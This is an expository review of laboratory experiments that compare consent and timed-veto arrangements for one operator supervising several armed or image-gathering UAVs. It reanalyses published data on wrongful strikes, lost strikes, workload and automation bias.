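# Laboratory experiments on timed veto and consent in multi-UAV strike supervision

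## What timed veto and consent are, and how experiments measure them

Timed veto and consent are two ways of keeping one person in charge of the weapons on several unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones) flown by software. When a UAV is about to attack, the software alerts the operator. Under consent, the UAV attacks only if the operator approves. Under timed veto, the UAV attacks when a countdown ends unless the operator has stopped the strike. From about 2002, researchers had volunteers do this work in simulators and counted how often the volunteers allowed a wrong strike or missed a valid one.

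The operator's job in such a system is called supervisory control. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, define it as monitoring a complex system and intervening intermittently through some automated agent. The idea of one person running several UAVs depends on the spare time this intermittent work leaves. They describe UAV control as nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft flying, the next steers it along a route and around threats, and the outermost covers the mission, including sensors and weapons. Flying one aircraft by hand leaves little attention for its mission, let alone for a second aircraft, so the innermost loop has to be fully automatic before anyone can supervise several. Veto and consent mostly govern decisions in the outermost loop, such as whether an image shows a target or whether a weapon may fire.

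The military motive for multi-UAV supervision is staffing. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, predicts that armies will want a single operator to handle multiple vehicles on top of the operator's existing tasks. It divides the supervisor's work into five roles: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. A veto is an intervention, and its quality is limited by how well the operator monitored the machine beforehand.

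### Levels 5 and 6, and Billings's two definitions

The usual vocabulary for dividing decisions between people and computers comes from work on undersea robots. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described ten levels of automation. In the short version that Cummings and Mitchell reprint, the computer gives no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards; at level 10 it ignores the person. Consent is therefore level 5 and timed veto is level 6, the last level at which a person can still prevent the action. *Automation as alien*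 (Sheridan, 2014) gives a nine-step scale for air traffic controllers that also puts consent at step 5 and timed veto at step 6.

The wording of level 6 has changed. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management*, a master's thesis that compares the two arrangements, reproduces the 1978 version, in which the computer "informs human in plenty of time to stop it". The short version has "restricted time" instead. A veto is a fairly comfortable safeguard when the operator has plenty of time, but when time is restricted, its effectiveness depends on how long the window is and what else the operator is doing. Cummings and Mitchell gave their operators up to 30 seconds, and experiments on checking target images used a 15-second time-out.

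Sheridan raises the same worry about air traffic controllers when an automatic alert calls them back to the screen. The controller has to drop an unrelated task, look at the situation, understand it, decide what to do, and then communicate with the aircraft. A drone operator has to fit nearly the same sequence into the veto window.

Reducing the scale to a ten-line table also removed much other detail. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that the original table ran to three pages and that its title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step". A level therefore describes one decision, not a drone or a mission. A UAV can hold its altitude with no human involvement and still need approval to fire. The function that matters most for timed veto is "stop", and Johnson and colleagues also note that the scheme's list of functions omits it, even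 though level 6 presupposes a way for the person to stop the computer.

Cummings and Mitchell make a related criticism of earlier UAV experiments, which applied one level of automation to all the control loops together. If the automation of flying, navigation and weapons all changes at once, nobody can tell which change helped the operator, so their own simulator held the two inner loops constant. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the levels predict human performance well enough to guide design. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan himself as being surprised at how seriously people took the published levels. It is safest to treat "level 5" and "level 6" as labels for two procedures and not to predict performance from the numbers.

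In the NASA memorandum *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) calls the procedures management by consent and management by exception, names that come from airliners. Under management by consent, the automation operates on its own once it has its goals, but it "requires consent from its manager" before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example is the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation can perform every action the mission requires and "performs them unless the pilot takes exception". His example is the flight management computer, which will fly an entire trip as programmed unless the pilots enter a change.

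Billings's definition of exception covers a pilot who can interrupt at any point during a long flight. It doesn't mention a countdown or an announcement before each action. Timed veto is narrower, because the computer announces each action and the chance to object expires. Papers on UAVs still call timed veto "management by exception", and so does the rest of this text where the context makes the countdown clear. The meaning of a level number also depends on the scale. Reynolds places consent at levels 6 and 7, and exception at levels 8 and 9, of a different ten-level scale by the researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley, so "level 6" alone could mean either consent or exception.

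Billings liked consent because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what the system is about to do, but he said the consent has to be informed. He wanted more research on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. The same risk applies to an operator who approves dozens of correct strikes in a row before a wrong one comes up.

### What happens when the operator does nothing

An attentive operator with enough time could get the same results under both arrangements, by approving the right strikes or letting them proceed, and refusing or vetoing the wrong ones. If the operator does nothing, the weapon fires under timed veto but stays on the aircraft under consent. This is true whatever the reason for not responding, whether the operator has decided to let the strike proceed or is distracted by a message on another screen.

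A proposed target is either right or wrong, and the UAV either strikes it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The operator's role in each outcome differs between timed veto and consent.

| Outcome | Under exception (timed veto) | Under consent |
|---|---|---|
| Right target, struck | Operator left it alone or never looked | Operator approved |
| Right target, not struck (lost strike) | Operator vetoed it | Operator refused or did not answer in time |
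| Wrong target, struck (wrongful strike) | Operator left it alone or never looked | Operator approved |
| Wrong target, not struck | Operator vetoed it | Operator refused or did not answer in time |

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the software announces 100 strikes, of which 10 are wrong and 90 are right. The operator attends to 80% of each kind in time, which is 8 wrong strikes and 72 right ones. The other 2 wrong and 18 right strikes go unexamined. Of the strikes attended to, the operator stops 75% of the wrong ones (6 of 8) and mistakenly stops 5% of the right ones (3.6 of 72, an average over many such runs).

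Under exception, the UAVs carry out 4 wrongful strikes, 2 that the operator examined and let pass and 2 that the operator never examined. A valid strike is lost only if the operator vetoes it by mistake, which accounts for 3.6 lost strikes.

Under consent, none of the unexamined strikes happen, because nobody approved them. This prevents 2 wrong strikes but loses 18 right ones. Of the strikes the operator examined, 2 wrong ones were approved and 3.6 right ones were mistakenly refused, so the totals are 2 wrongful strikes and 21.6 lost strikes.

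| Result per 100 announcements | Exception | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Right target, struck | 86.4 | 68.4 |
| Lost strikes | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Wrongful strikes | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong target, not struck | 6 | 8 |

Exception and consent differ only in what happens to announcements the operator doesn't examine in time. If $W$ is the number of wrong proposals, $R$ the number of right ones and $a$ the share that the operator attends to in time, then consent prevents $W(1-a)$ wrongful strikes and loses $R(1-a)$ valid ones. In the example, it prevents 2 and loses 18, a ratio of one to nine. The ratio depends only on how often the software is right, while the size of the difference also depends on attention. There is no difference if the operator attends to every announcement in time. If the operator attends to only half, exception gives 6.25 wrongful strikes and consent 1.25, but consent loses 47.25 valid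 strikes and exception 2.25. On these numbers, consent is the better choice if one wrongful strike is worse than nine lost valid ones, which the calculation cannot determine.

The example assumes that people watch equally often and judge equally well under both arrangements, which may not be true. If approving becomes a habit and the operator under consent refuses only half of the wrong strikes examined, the wrongful strikes rise from 2 to 4, and consent loses its advantage over exception. But having to answer every request might also make the operator look at more of them. The example also treats an unanswered request as a permanently lost strike, whereas a real UAV could sometimes circle and repeat the request. Experiments are needed to measure how much behaviour changes with the arrangement.

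Pilots' stated preferences are at least consistent with the arithmetic. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent and most often cited control as the reason. High workload, high time pressure and low task criticality shifted their preference towards exception. A busy pilot will leave requests unanswered, and consent works less well when that happens. For weapons, these considerations conflict, because the operator may be very busy, which favours exception, but the task is extremely critical, which favours consent. A survey of preferences also can't show which arrangement produces fewer errors.

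### Omission, commission and automation bias

In everyday use, an error of omission is a failure to do something required, and an error of commission is doing something wrong. By these definitions, an operator who approves a wrongful strike under consent makes an error of commission, while one who fails to veto it under exception makes an error of omission.

Some studies classify errors differently. Cummings and Mitchell measure errors of commission as "the number of weapons incorrectly released on the wrong targets" at every level of automation they tested. At the lowest level the operator fires the weapon, while at the highest the software fires it unless the operator intervenes. The count works as a measure of outcomes, because a weapon on the wrong target is a wrong action by the system as a whole. But a reader who takes "commission" to describe the operator will conclude that people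 with a veto ordered the wrong strikes, when they actually failed to stop them.

From here on, "wrongful strike" means the outcome, whatever caused it, and "omission" and "commission" describe only what the operator did. Where a study counts weapons on wrong targets as "commission errors", this report calls them wrongful strikes. Under exception, a lost strike comes from a mistaken veto, which is an error of commission. Under consent, it can come from a mistaken refusal or from a failure to answer, and studies that report only the total number of lost strikes don't show which occurred.

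One possible cause of wrongful strikes under either arrangement is automation bias, which Cummings and Mitchell describe as not seeking evidence against a computer's recommendation. It is well known outside weapons research. Chen and colleagues report a 2008 experiment by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in which people supervised a simulated system with an aid that diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong. The aid improved overall performance on both the main task and a secondary one, but about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

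Bias is hard to identify from a count of wrongful strikes. In the worked example, exception produces 4 wrongful strikes, and the operator attended to 2 of them. Only those 2 could show an operator accepting the software's choice without looking for contrary evidence. The operator may have missed the other 2 just because the queue was full, although operators who trust the software too much may also stop looking in the first place. To separate these cases, an experimenter has to record what the operator opened, looked at or asked for before the countdown ended.

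### Measures and designs

Accuracy is the most common measure of performance, but it can mislead for this question. In the example, exception produces the correct result on 92.4 of 100 announcements and consent on only 76.4, yet exception produces twice as many wrongful strikes. An operator who never used the veto would still score 90%. The miss rate, the share of wrong proposals that the operator fails to stop, is more informative. It is 40% under exception and 20% under consent. Measuring it requires a decent number of wrong proposals, because a session with only three can only give a participant a miss rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

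Response time is the time from when an announcement appears to when the operator answers, and a short one may mean the operator answered carelessly. Under consent, every strike that goes ahead has a response time. Under exception, an operator can let a strike proceed by doing nothing, so there may be no response to time. An average over vetoes alone therefore covers different decisions from an average over all approvals, and comparing the two needs caution.

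Most researchers measure workload with the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire that participants fill in after a run. They rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full procedure, participants also compare the six in pairs and say which mattered more, and the researcher uses their answers to weight the ratings into a total between 0 and 100. Many studies just average the six ratings. Reynolds notes that too little workload can hurt performance as well as too much, and that designs that lighten the operator's work often reduce awareness of what the system is doing. He recommends measuring workload and awareness together.

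The second of these is situation awareness. Endsley, as described by Reynolds, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. A drone operator might notice a message that headquarters has cancelled a target, realise that one of the UAVs is still heading for it, and foresee that this UAV will fire within the minute. Researchers test situation awareness with probes, which are questions about the situation asked during a run or in a pause. Cummings and Mitchell sent their probes through a chat window, where they looked like ordinary queries from commanders.

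Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that operators who answer probe questions correctly may still lack awareness when they need it. They therefore used wrongful strikes as a second, performance-based measure of situation awareness. This measure reflects an outcome that matters, but it doesn't separate poor awareness from other causes of a wrongful strike. An operator who knew a strike was wrong but pressed the veto button a second too late would count as unaware.

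In a within-subjects design, every participant works under every condition, so each person's results can be compared across conditions, but practice in one run can carry over into the next. In a between-subjects design, each participant works under only one condition. This avoids carry-over, but differences between people can be mistaken for differences between conditions, especially in small groups. Cummings and Mitchell combined the two designs by giving each participant one level of automation but both light and heavy replanning (changes to the mission while it was under way). They therefore compared light and heavy replanning using the same people, but compared veto with the other levels of automation using different people.

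## Direct comparisons of consent and veto in checking target images

Only a few researchers have compared consent with exception by giving people the same simulated UAV task under both. In most of their experiments, participants classified images and no weapon was involved. An early experiment favoured consent, but later ones showed little difference between the two. In at least one of the later experiments, participants hardly ever let the software act on its own, so they did nearly the same work under both.

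### Ruff's two experiments

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published an early comparison in which participants supervised up to four simulated UAVs under manual control, consent or exception. The researchers also varied the number of UAVs and how often the software's advice was right. According to Cummings and Mitchell, consent had significant advantages over manual control and produced the best performance and situation awareness of the three levels. Reynolds also reports that missions ran more efficiently under consent than under exception.

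Trust followed a similar pattern. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), a review of multi-vehicle experiments, reports that trust in less reliable software fell as the number of vehicles grew. It also reports that trust improved when the operator took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions. This is consistent with the idea that people look at more requests when they have to answer each one.

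The experiment is a reason to expect consent to do better, but it is limited as evidence about strikes. Ruff and his colleagues applied one level of automation to navigation and mission tasks together, the design Cummings and Mitchell criticise, so the advantage of consent may have come partly from tasks unrelated to targets. None of the three later accounts reports how many wrong targets were accepted or struck, so there is no miss rate.

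Ruff published a follow-up with Calhoun, Draper, Fontejon and Guilfoos in 2004, and later authors disagree about what it found. Reynolds writes that exception led to higher workload and poorer performance than consent. Cummings and Mitchell write that there was no difference, but in a review with Bruni and colleagues they cite the 2002 and 2004 experiments together and conclude that consent was superior.

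Reynolds's own account also seems inconsistent. He reports higher workload under exception, but later cites the 2004 experiment as a sign that its workload questionnaire, the Modified Cooper-Harper scale, may not have been sensitive enough for this kind of simulator. Researchers usually say that about a scale when the ratings didn't differ. Perhaps exception did worse on some measures and equally well on others, which would make each summary partly right. None of these authors gives figures for the follow-up, so it shouldn't count for much on either side.

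Reynolds reports that participants in the follow-up typically answered the images themselves and didn't wait for the software to process them. This detail is more useful than the disputed verdict. If they did so nearly every time, the timer rarely took effect, exception worked almost the same way as consent, and a finding of no difference would be unsurprising. Participants in Reynolds's own experiment behaved the same way, and his figures can be used to work out how much this matters.

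### The image task in Reynolds's experiment

Reynolds recruited 24 students with an average age of 22 from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. Eight were training as pilots and eight as air traffic controllers. The other eight, who studied human factors, served as a baseline. After five minutes of practice, each student flew one mission under consent and one under exception, in random order. Everyone received $15, and the best performer won another $100.

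The simulator was MIIIRO (Multi-modal Immersive Intelligent Interface for Remote Operations), which IA Tech designed with support from the Air Force Research Laboratory. One screen showed a map of the aircraft and their routes, and a second showed the images they sent back. The flying was fully automatic. At 15 preset points along the route, an image appeared for the participant to check.

Every image contained at least one ground vehicle, but not always a threat. Threats and harmless vehicles differed in colour. An automatic target recogniser drew a red box around anything it classified as a threat, and Reynolds set its accuracy at 80%. The participant's job was to check the boxes, correct any errors by clicking on vehicles to add or remove boxes, and then accept or reject the image.

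Under consent, the participant had to process every image by hand. Under exception, the software processed an image after 15 seconds unless the participant had already done so. A participant who needed longer could press a hold button before time ran out to reset the clock to 15 seconds. Operators may not be able to extend the time limit this way when a UAV is approaching a target at a scheduled time.

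Accepting an image did not lead to a weapon being fired, so an error in this task was a wrong classification. Treating it as a wrongful or lost strike requires assuming that a UAV would have fired at whatever was in the box.

Participants also had two other tasks. Twice per mission, an unknown aircraft appeared on the map as a red symbol, and the participant had to click on it and enter a code. A status light also changed occasionally from green to yellow or red, and the participant had to type a string of numbers to restore it. These tasks competed with the images for attention, as messages and replanning would in a real control station.

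Reynolds's method section doesn't state how many aircraft each participant supervised. It describes the route of a single aircraft but elsewhere allows for one or more on the map. His missions came from Wasson's 2005 thesis at the same university, *The Effect of Level of Automation and Operator-to-Vehicle Ratio on Operator Workload*, which varied the number of vehicles per operator. Citing Reynolds's figures as results for a particular number of UAVs would therefore be unsafe.

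He expected consent to give better accuracy and situation awareness, and exception to give faster responses and lower workload. He found none of these differences. The table shows his averages next to those he quotes from Wasson for the same missions.

| Average | Reynolds, consent | Reynolds, exception | Wasson, consent | Wasson, exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images processed correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 89% | 88% |
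| Time to process an image | 3.5 s | 3.7 s | 4.6 s | 6.0 s |
| Time to deal with the status light | 8.4 s | 8.1 s | 8.9 s | 11.0 s |
| Time to deal with an unknown aircraft | 7.5 s | 6.9 s | 8.8 s | 8.0 s |

Workload on the NASA-TLX was 37.8 out of 100 under consent and 38.6 under exception. Participants rated their own situation awareness at 4.2 out of 5 under both. The awareness ratings deserve little weight because they stayed high regardless of performance. Participants got no feedback, and those who missed an event usually didn't know it.

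Participants were 95.5% accurate, compared with about 80% for someone who left everything to the recogniser. At that rate, the recogniser got roughly 3 of the 15 images in each mission wrong, while participants got about 0.7 wrong on average. If all the participants' errors were recogniser mistakes they failed to correct, the miss rate was about 23% under consent and 22% under exception. If some were images that the recogniser had right and the participant changed, the miss rate was lower. Reynolds doesn't separate the two kinds of error, although they correspond to wrongful and lost strikes.

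Some participants said they wouldn't risk marking a friendly vehicle even when they had very little doubt. This caution prevents wrongful strikes but also means missing legitimate ones, and an overall accuracy score doesn't show this tradeoff.

### Why a 15-second window could hardly matter

Under exception, the time window was about four times as long as participants needed for an image. In Reynolds's software logs, no participant let the clock run out more than once. With 24 participants and 15 images each, the software therefore processed at most 24 of 360 images, or just under 7%. Participants processed the rest themselves, as they did under consent.

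This means the default could have made only a small difference. An image left to the recogniser had an 80% chance of being right, about 15 points lower than the roughly 95.5% chance for an image that a participant checked. If every participant had let one image in 15 go through unchecked, the average score under exception would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

Reynolds similarly writes that a participant who ignores the automatic processing is in effect flying the same mission as under consent. Most participants found the timer more of a nuisance than a help. He suggests that a shorter time-out might have led them to rely on the automation more.

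The images made the time window even less important. Most were easy to judge at a glance, and a few were so unclear that more time didn't help and participants guessed. Reynolds had lowered the resolution to make participants study the images for longer, but they still decided quickly. Time pressure matters most when a few more seconds of looking would improve a decision, which was rarely the case in this task.

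Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Reynolds reports a power of 0.052 for the accuracy comparison and says that reasonable power would probably have required a far larger sample than was feasible. He calculated this figure from the difference he observed, which was only about a tenth of a percentage point, so it doesn't show whether the experiment could have detected a larger difference. A test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time when no difference exists, so power calculated for a difference of almost nothing will be close to 5% even in a large experiment.

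The experiment could have missed a small difference in accuracy. From the variance that Reynolds reports, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of consent to about 2 in favour of exception. The design had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, which is a little under half an image per mission. That sensitivity is quite good for overall accuracy, mainly because each person worked under both arrangements.

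The experiment provides much weaker evidence about wrongful strikes. Operators could miss a recogniser error on only about 3 images per mission, so a difference of 2 points in overall accuracy, or 0.3 of an image, corresponds to about 10 points in miss rate. For example, management by exception could have raised the miss rate from 20% to 28%, and the experiment would probably not have detected it.

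Participants left at most one of the 15 images to the timer, too few for the experiment to detect an effect of the default. They would have had to leave about 3 to lower accuracy by the 3 points that the experiment could reliably detect.

Reynolds's result suggests only that a background timer doesn't make people noticeably worse at checking easy images when they have ample time and a reason to stay alert. It has almost no bearing on what happens when the operator can't get to every image in time, which is when consent and exception differ by design.

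Wasson's participants were slower, taking 4.6 seconds per image under consent and 6.0 under exception, and their results may show what happens when people do use the timer. Reynolds points out that images left to the timer raise the average, since each takes at least 15 seconds. If participants handled the other images equally fast under both arrangements, leaving about 13% of all images to the timer would produce the 1.4-second gap. Leaving that many to a recogniser that is right 80% of the time would lower accuracy by about one point, which matches the difference between Wasson's 89% and 88%.

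The match may well be a coincidence, as the averages are rounded and participants may just have worked more slowly under exception. Wasson also used different people for the two arrangements. Still, the arithmetic of defaults predicts this pattern. Reynolds thinks his $100 prize may explain why his participants were faster than Wasson's, since Wasson's prize was only $20. Some of Reynolds's participants found the task boring, and many told him that the prize or the contest with the other groups had kept them attentive, incentives that an operator halfway through a long shift does not have.

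### Later Air Force experiments with separate levels for each task

The Air Force Research Laboratory later used a simulator that avoids one weakness of the early work by letting an experimenter change the level of automation for one task while holding the others constant. Johnson, Leen and colleagues (2005), in *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control*, defined separate levels for four tasks: allocating jobs to vehicles, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons.

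Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, review the experiments that followed. These varied the automation of allocation, routing and image analysis, and the review reports no weapon releases. In at least one experiment, the medium level of automation for images required the participant to consent to the software's recommendation, while the highest level required a response only to veto it. The review does not compare error rates under consent and veto, but it is useful here because it shows how people behave as automation increases.

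In the first experiment, participants took longer over routing when automation was high, because they checked the imperfect aid's advice. A veto saves effort only if the operator lets some proposals pass unchecked, and errors get through in those proposals.

In a later experiment, participants grew complacent at the higher level of automation and, for instance, missed a routing error that came after a series of correct routes. At the lower level, where they did more of the work, their performance depended less on the software's reliability. This agrees with Ruff's 2002 result, though the task in the later experiment was choosing routes and the levels were simply "low" and "high".

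Mixing levels of automation caused a different problem. Participants allocated new jobs to the vehicles and then rerouted them, and they finished both steps faster when the steps had similar levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the slowdown with mixed levels partly to mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about how the automation is set. Such an error could be serious with weapons, because an operator who believes that a strike is waiting for approval when a countdown is running will allow the strike by doing nothing.

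Several of the experiments let the level of automation for image analysis change during a mission. Participants did better when the software raised or lowered the level according to their performance than when the level was fixed. At first the software kept them mostly at high levels, where complacency is more likely, and the researchers had to adjust it so that the level came down more easily. It isn't clear that matching the level to performance helped. In a later experiment with 24 participants, a group whose levels followed performance did about as well as a group whose levels changed with elapsed time, so the change itself may make people more alert.

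When participants could set the level themselves, extraversion predicted their choice, with highly extraverted people choosing the level with only a veto and less extraverted people choosing consent. Any study that compares operators who prefer a veto with operators who prefer consent therefore partly compares different kinds of people. Reynolds avoided this by assigning every participant to both levels.

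### A larger comparison, with review after the fact

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues ran a larger, more recent comparison. Their participants supervised four UAVs that photographed soldiers in a desert town and labelled each as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, the participant chose a route free of enemies for a supply convoy. No weapon was involved here either. Each participant flew four five-minute missions, each at a different level of automation, in varying order.

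Under consent, the software preselected a label, and the participant had to confirm or change it. Under what Rebensky and colleagues call veto, the software marked the target and filed it as solved, and the participant could open the file and change the label, with no countdown. Rebensky and colleagues place this condition at level 7 of the Sheridan-Verplank scale, one step above timed veto. A wrong label on a map, unlike a weapon strike, can be undone, so the condition resembles timed veto only in that not responding counts as agreement.

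Participants correctly identified 89.1% of targets under consent and 88.5% under veto, a difference that was not significant. Both were better than the 84.3% they achieved when they had to label everything themselves. Workload also did not differ significantly, at 54.0 under consent and 52.6 under veto.

In each mission, the UAVs mislabelled two targets and flew past two others without photographing them. Under veto, participants left the highest share of wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the overlooked targets than under consent. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants became complacent, and they recommend requiring human consent for identifying targets.

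The overall percentages obscure how well participants corrected wrong labels, because the software labelled 22 of the missions' 26 targets correctly. If the percentages are shares of all 26, a participant who did nothing under veto would have scored 84.6%. The actual 88.5% would then mean that the average participant corrected only about one of the four errors, and the gap between veto and consent would be about a seventh of a target. The correction rate for wrong labels is closer to the miss rate that matters for strikes.

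That evidence is only suggestive. Each mission had just two wrong labels, too few for a precise miss rate, and Rebensky and colleagues report no significance test for the corrections. They also analysed only 41 of their 49 participants. Six of the eight they removed were outliers in how much they trusted the UAVs or how many pictures they took by hand, both of which were outcomes of the study. People with unusually high or low trust are likely to behave most differently when they no longer have to confirm each label.

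Operators can also come to give consent out of habit. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues review work by Dunlap and colleagues (2006), who built a control system for four to eight simulated combat UAVs. The UAVs proposed a plan, and the operator could accept it, reject it or submit another. In one experiment, operators grew used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and at higher levels of automation the UAVs destroyed more objects that were not targets. Because the experiment simulated strikes rather than image labelling, its finding is more relevant to weapons than most of the others. But the review doesn't give the number of wrongful strikes or compare consent with timed veto, so we can't tell from it whether the same operators would have stopped more or fewer of those strikes under timed veto.

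## A strike simulator with a 30-second veto

The image-checking experiments involved no weapons. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes a simulator called MAUVE (Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment), in which UAVs fired on their targets unless the operator stopped them during a countdown of up to 30 seconds. In their later journal article on the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell concluded that operators with the veto showed automation bias. The experiment's counts of wrongful strikes don't support that conclusion, but they are valuable because few other experiments have counted such strikes under a timed veto.

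### One strike, step by step

Each operator supervised four UAVs on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The UAVs flew themselves along planned routes from target to target. One screen showed a map with the UAVs, the targets and the areas where enemy fire could hit a UAV. A second showed each UAV's schedule and status messages, and a chat box in which simulated commanders sent orders and questions.

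If everything went to plan, a UAV reached its target 30 seconds before the arming window opened and circled there. The arming window lasted 10 seconds, and the 20-second firing window followed immediately. Arming and firing each took 3 to 7 seconds, and the simulator would not start either action unless there was time to finish it before the firing window closed. A late UAV could still arm during the firing window, but no UAV could fire before that window opened. After firing, the UAV spent 45 seconds photographing the damage if the plan called for it, and then flew on.

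With the veto, the software armed and fired the weapons itself. Up to 30 seconds before each action, an "exception box" appeared next to that UAV's schedule, yellow for arming and red for firing. The box showed the target, the action and the seconds remaining, and the operator could use it to cancel. If the software acted as soon as each window opened, the arming countdown began 40 seconds before the weapon fired and the firing countdown began 10 seconds later. With 19 targets in a 30-minute session and no overlapping strikes, at least one countdown would have been running for nearly 13 minutes.

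Before arming or firing, the software checked that the UAV was at its target and inside the right time window, and before firing it also checked that the weapon was armed. It did not check the chat box, so if a commander cancelled a target there, the UAV would still attack it unless the operator used the exception box or took the target off the UAV's route. Removing the target took more steps, but the operator could do it as soon as the order arrived.

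The experiment had three other levels of automation. At all three, the operator had to press buttons to arm and fire each weapon, so no weapon fired if the operator did nothing. The "manual" level showed the schedule as a table of times, and the "passive" level showed it as a coloured timeline. The "active" level added an aid that highlighted busy periods and suggested postponing particular targets. Mitchell and colleagues match these three to levels 1, 2 and 4 of the Sheridan-Verplank scale, and the veto, which they call "super active", to level 6.

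### Operators, sessions and cancelled targets

Twelve people took part, three at each level of automation. They were students, reserve officer cadets and serving military personnel, with an average age of 26. Nine had piloting experience, averaging about 120 hours, but none had operated a military UAV. Each participant earned $10 an hour, and the best performer won $50.

Training lasted 90 to 120 minutes and ended with a 15-minute test run. Operators passed if they made no more than two replanning or targeting mistakes, according to *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), which uses the same data to model how many UAVs one person can handle. Two of the 12 operators needed an extra practice run to pass. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the operators were not experts and that more training could change the results significantly.

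Every operator then completed two 30-minute sessions, in varying order. Both sessions had 19 targets to destroy. The light session had 7 replanning events, which came one at a time, and the heavy session had 13, sometimes two or three within a minute. These events included new targets, new threat areas and UAV failures that forced a return to base. The simulation ran about four times as fast as real time, with UAVs flying at exaggerated speeds, to fit a strike lasting several hours into half an hour. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the faster pace partly made up for the task being simpler than a real one.

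Some targets were cancelled during a session. A red message in the chat box and a sound announced each cancellation. In this experiment, a wrongful strike meant destroying a target after such a message. The light session nominally had two cancelled targets and the heavy session three.

The technical report's summary mentions events in which a UAV "erroneously destroyed a friendly target", but the body of the report and its scoring rules describe only cancelled targets. The operator had to notice a clear order among other messages, work out which UAV it affected, and act before that UAV fired. The task did not require telling friend from enemy or judging an ambiguous image. Its error rate therefore shows how often people fail to carry out a cancellation in time, which may be very different from how often they fail to recognise a wrong target.

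### Wrongful and lost strikes

The 12 operators destroyed cancelled targets on 1 of 24 nominal opportunities (4%) in the light sessions and 7 of 36 (19%) in the heavy ones.

A wrongful strike was possible only if a UAV was at the cancelled target at the right time, so the true number of opportunities varied from person to person. An operator who had fallen behind schedule, or had already sent the UAV home, couldn't hit the target and got no credit for noticing the cancellation. Dividing by the nominal number of opportunities can therefore understate how often operators failed when a wrongful strike was possible, and can make an overloaded operator look careful.

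Mitchell and colleagues report that the difference between light and heavy sessions was significant, with p = 0.034. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each operator's two sessions and ignores operators whose results didn't change. The published figures fit a pattern in which five operators had more wrongful strikes in the heavy session, none had fewer, and seven had the same number in both. The usual large-sample formula gives 0.034 for this pattern, but five people is not a large sample. If replanning made no difference, each of the five would be equally likely to do worse in either session, and the probability that all five changed in the same direction would be

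$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625.$$

That is slightly above the 5% threshold that Mitchell and colleagues used. The heavy session also had three cancelled targets and the light session only two, so a somewhat higher count was likely anyway. It is still quite plausible that heavy replanning caused more wrongful strikes, because the heavy session had seven times as many with only one and a half times as many cancelled targets. But the evidence is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

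There is more evidence on lost strikes. For scoring, Mitchell and colleagues list the share of operators who missed each of the 19 targets. Converted to counts, these shares give 14 lost strikes out of 228 in the light sessions (6%) and 60 out of 228 in the heavy ones (26%). One target accounted for 9 of the 14 in the light sessions, and 10 of the 12 operators missed the most frequently missed target in the heavy sessions. The list doesn't separate the levels of automation, so we can't tell from it whether the veto saved valid strikes. Over the whole experiment, lost strikes outnumbered wrongful ones 74 to 8.

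### Wrongful strikes at each level of automation

The technical report's text doesn't give the number of wrongful strikes at each level, but it can be worked out from the statistics. There were eight wrongful strikes in 24 sessions, a mean of 0.333 per session, with a standard deviation of 0.565. This is only possible if one session had two strikes and six had one each. Only one wrongful strike occurred in the light sessions, so half of the operators must have hit at least one cancelled target in the heavy session.

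Mitchell and colleagues also write that manual operators hit the most cancelled targets, veto operators hit the second most, and operators at the passive and active levels tied for the fewest. Only one division of the seven heavy-session strikes fits this order and reproduces their reported p-value of 0.878 for differences between levels: three at the manual level, two at the veto level, and one each at the passive and active levels. The single light-session strike must then belong to either the passive or the active level.

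| Level | Who started the firing | Wrongful strikes, light | Wrongful strikes, heavy | Nominal opportunities, both sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Operator | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Passive and active combined | Operator | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Veto | Software | 0 | 2 | 15 |

Mitchell and colleagues counted 13 occasions on which veto operators correctly cancelled arming or firing. Adding the two wrongful strikes gives 15, which also supports this reconstruction because three operators would face 15 cancelled targets over two sessions.

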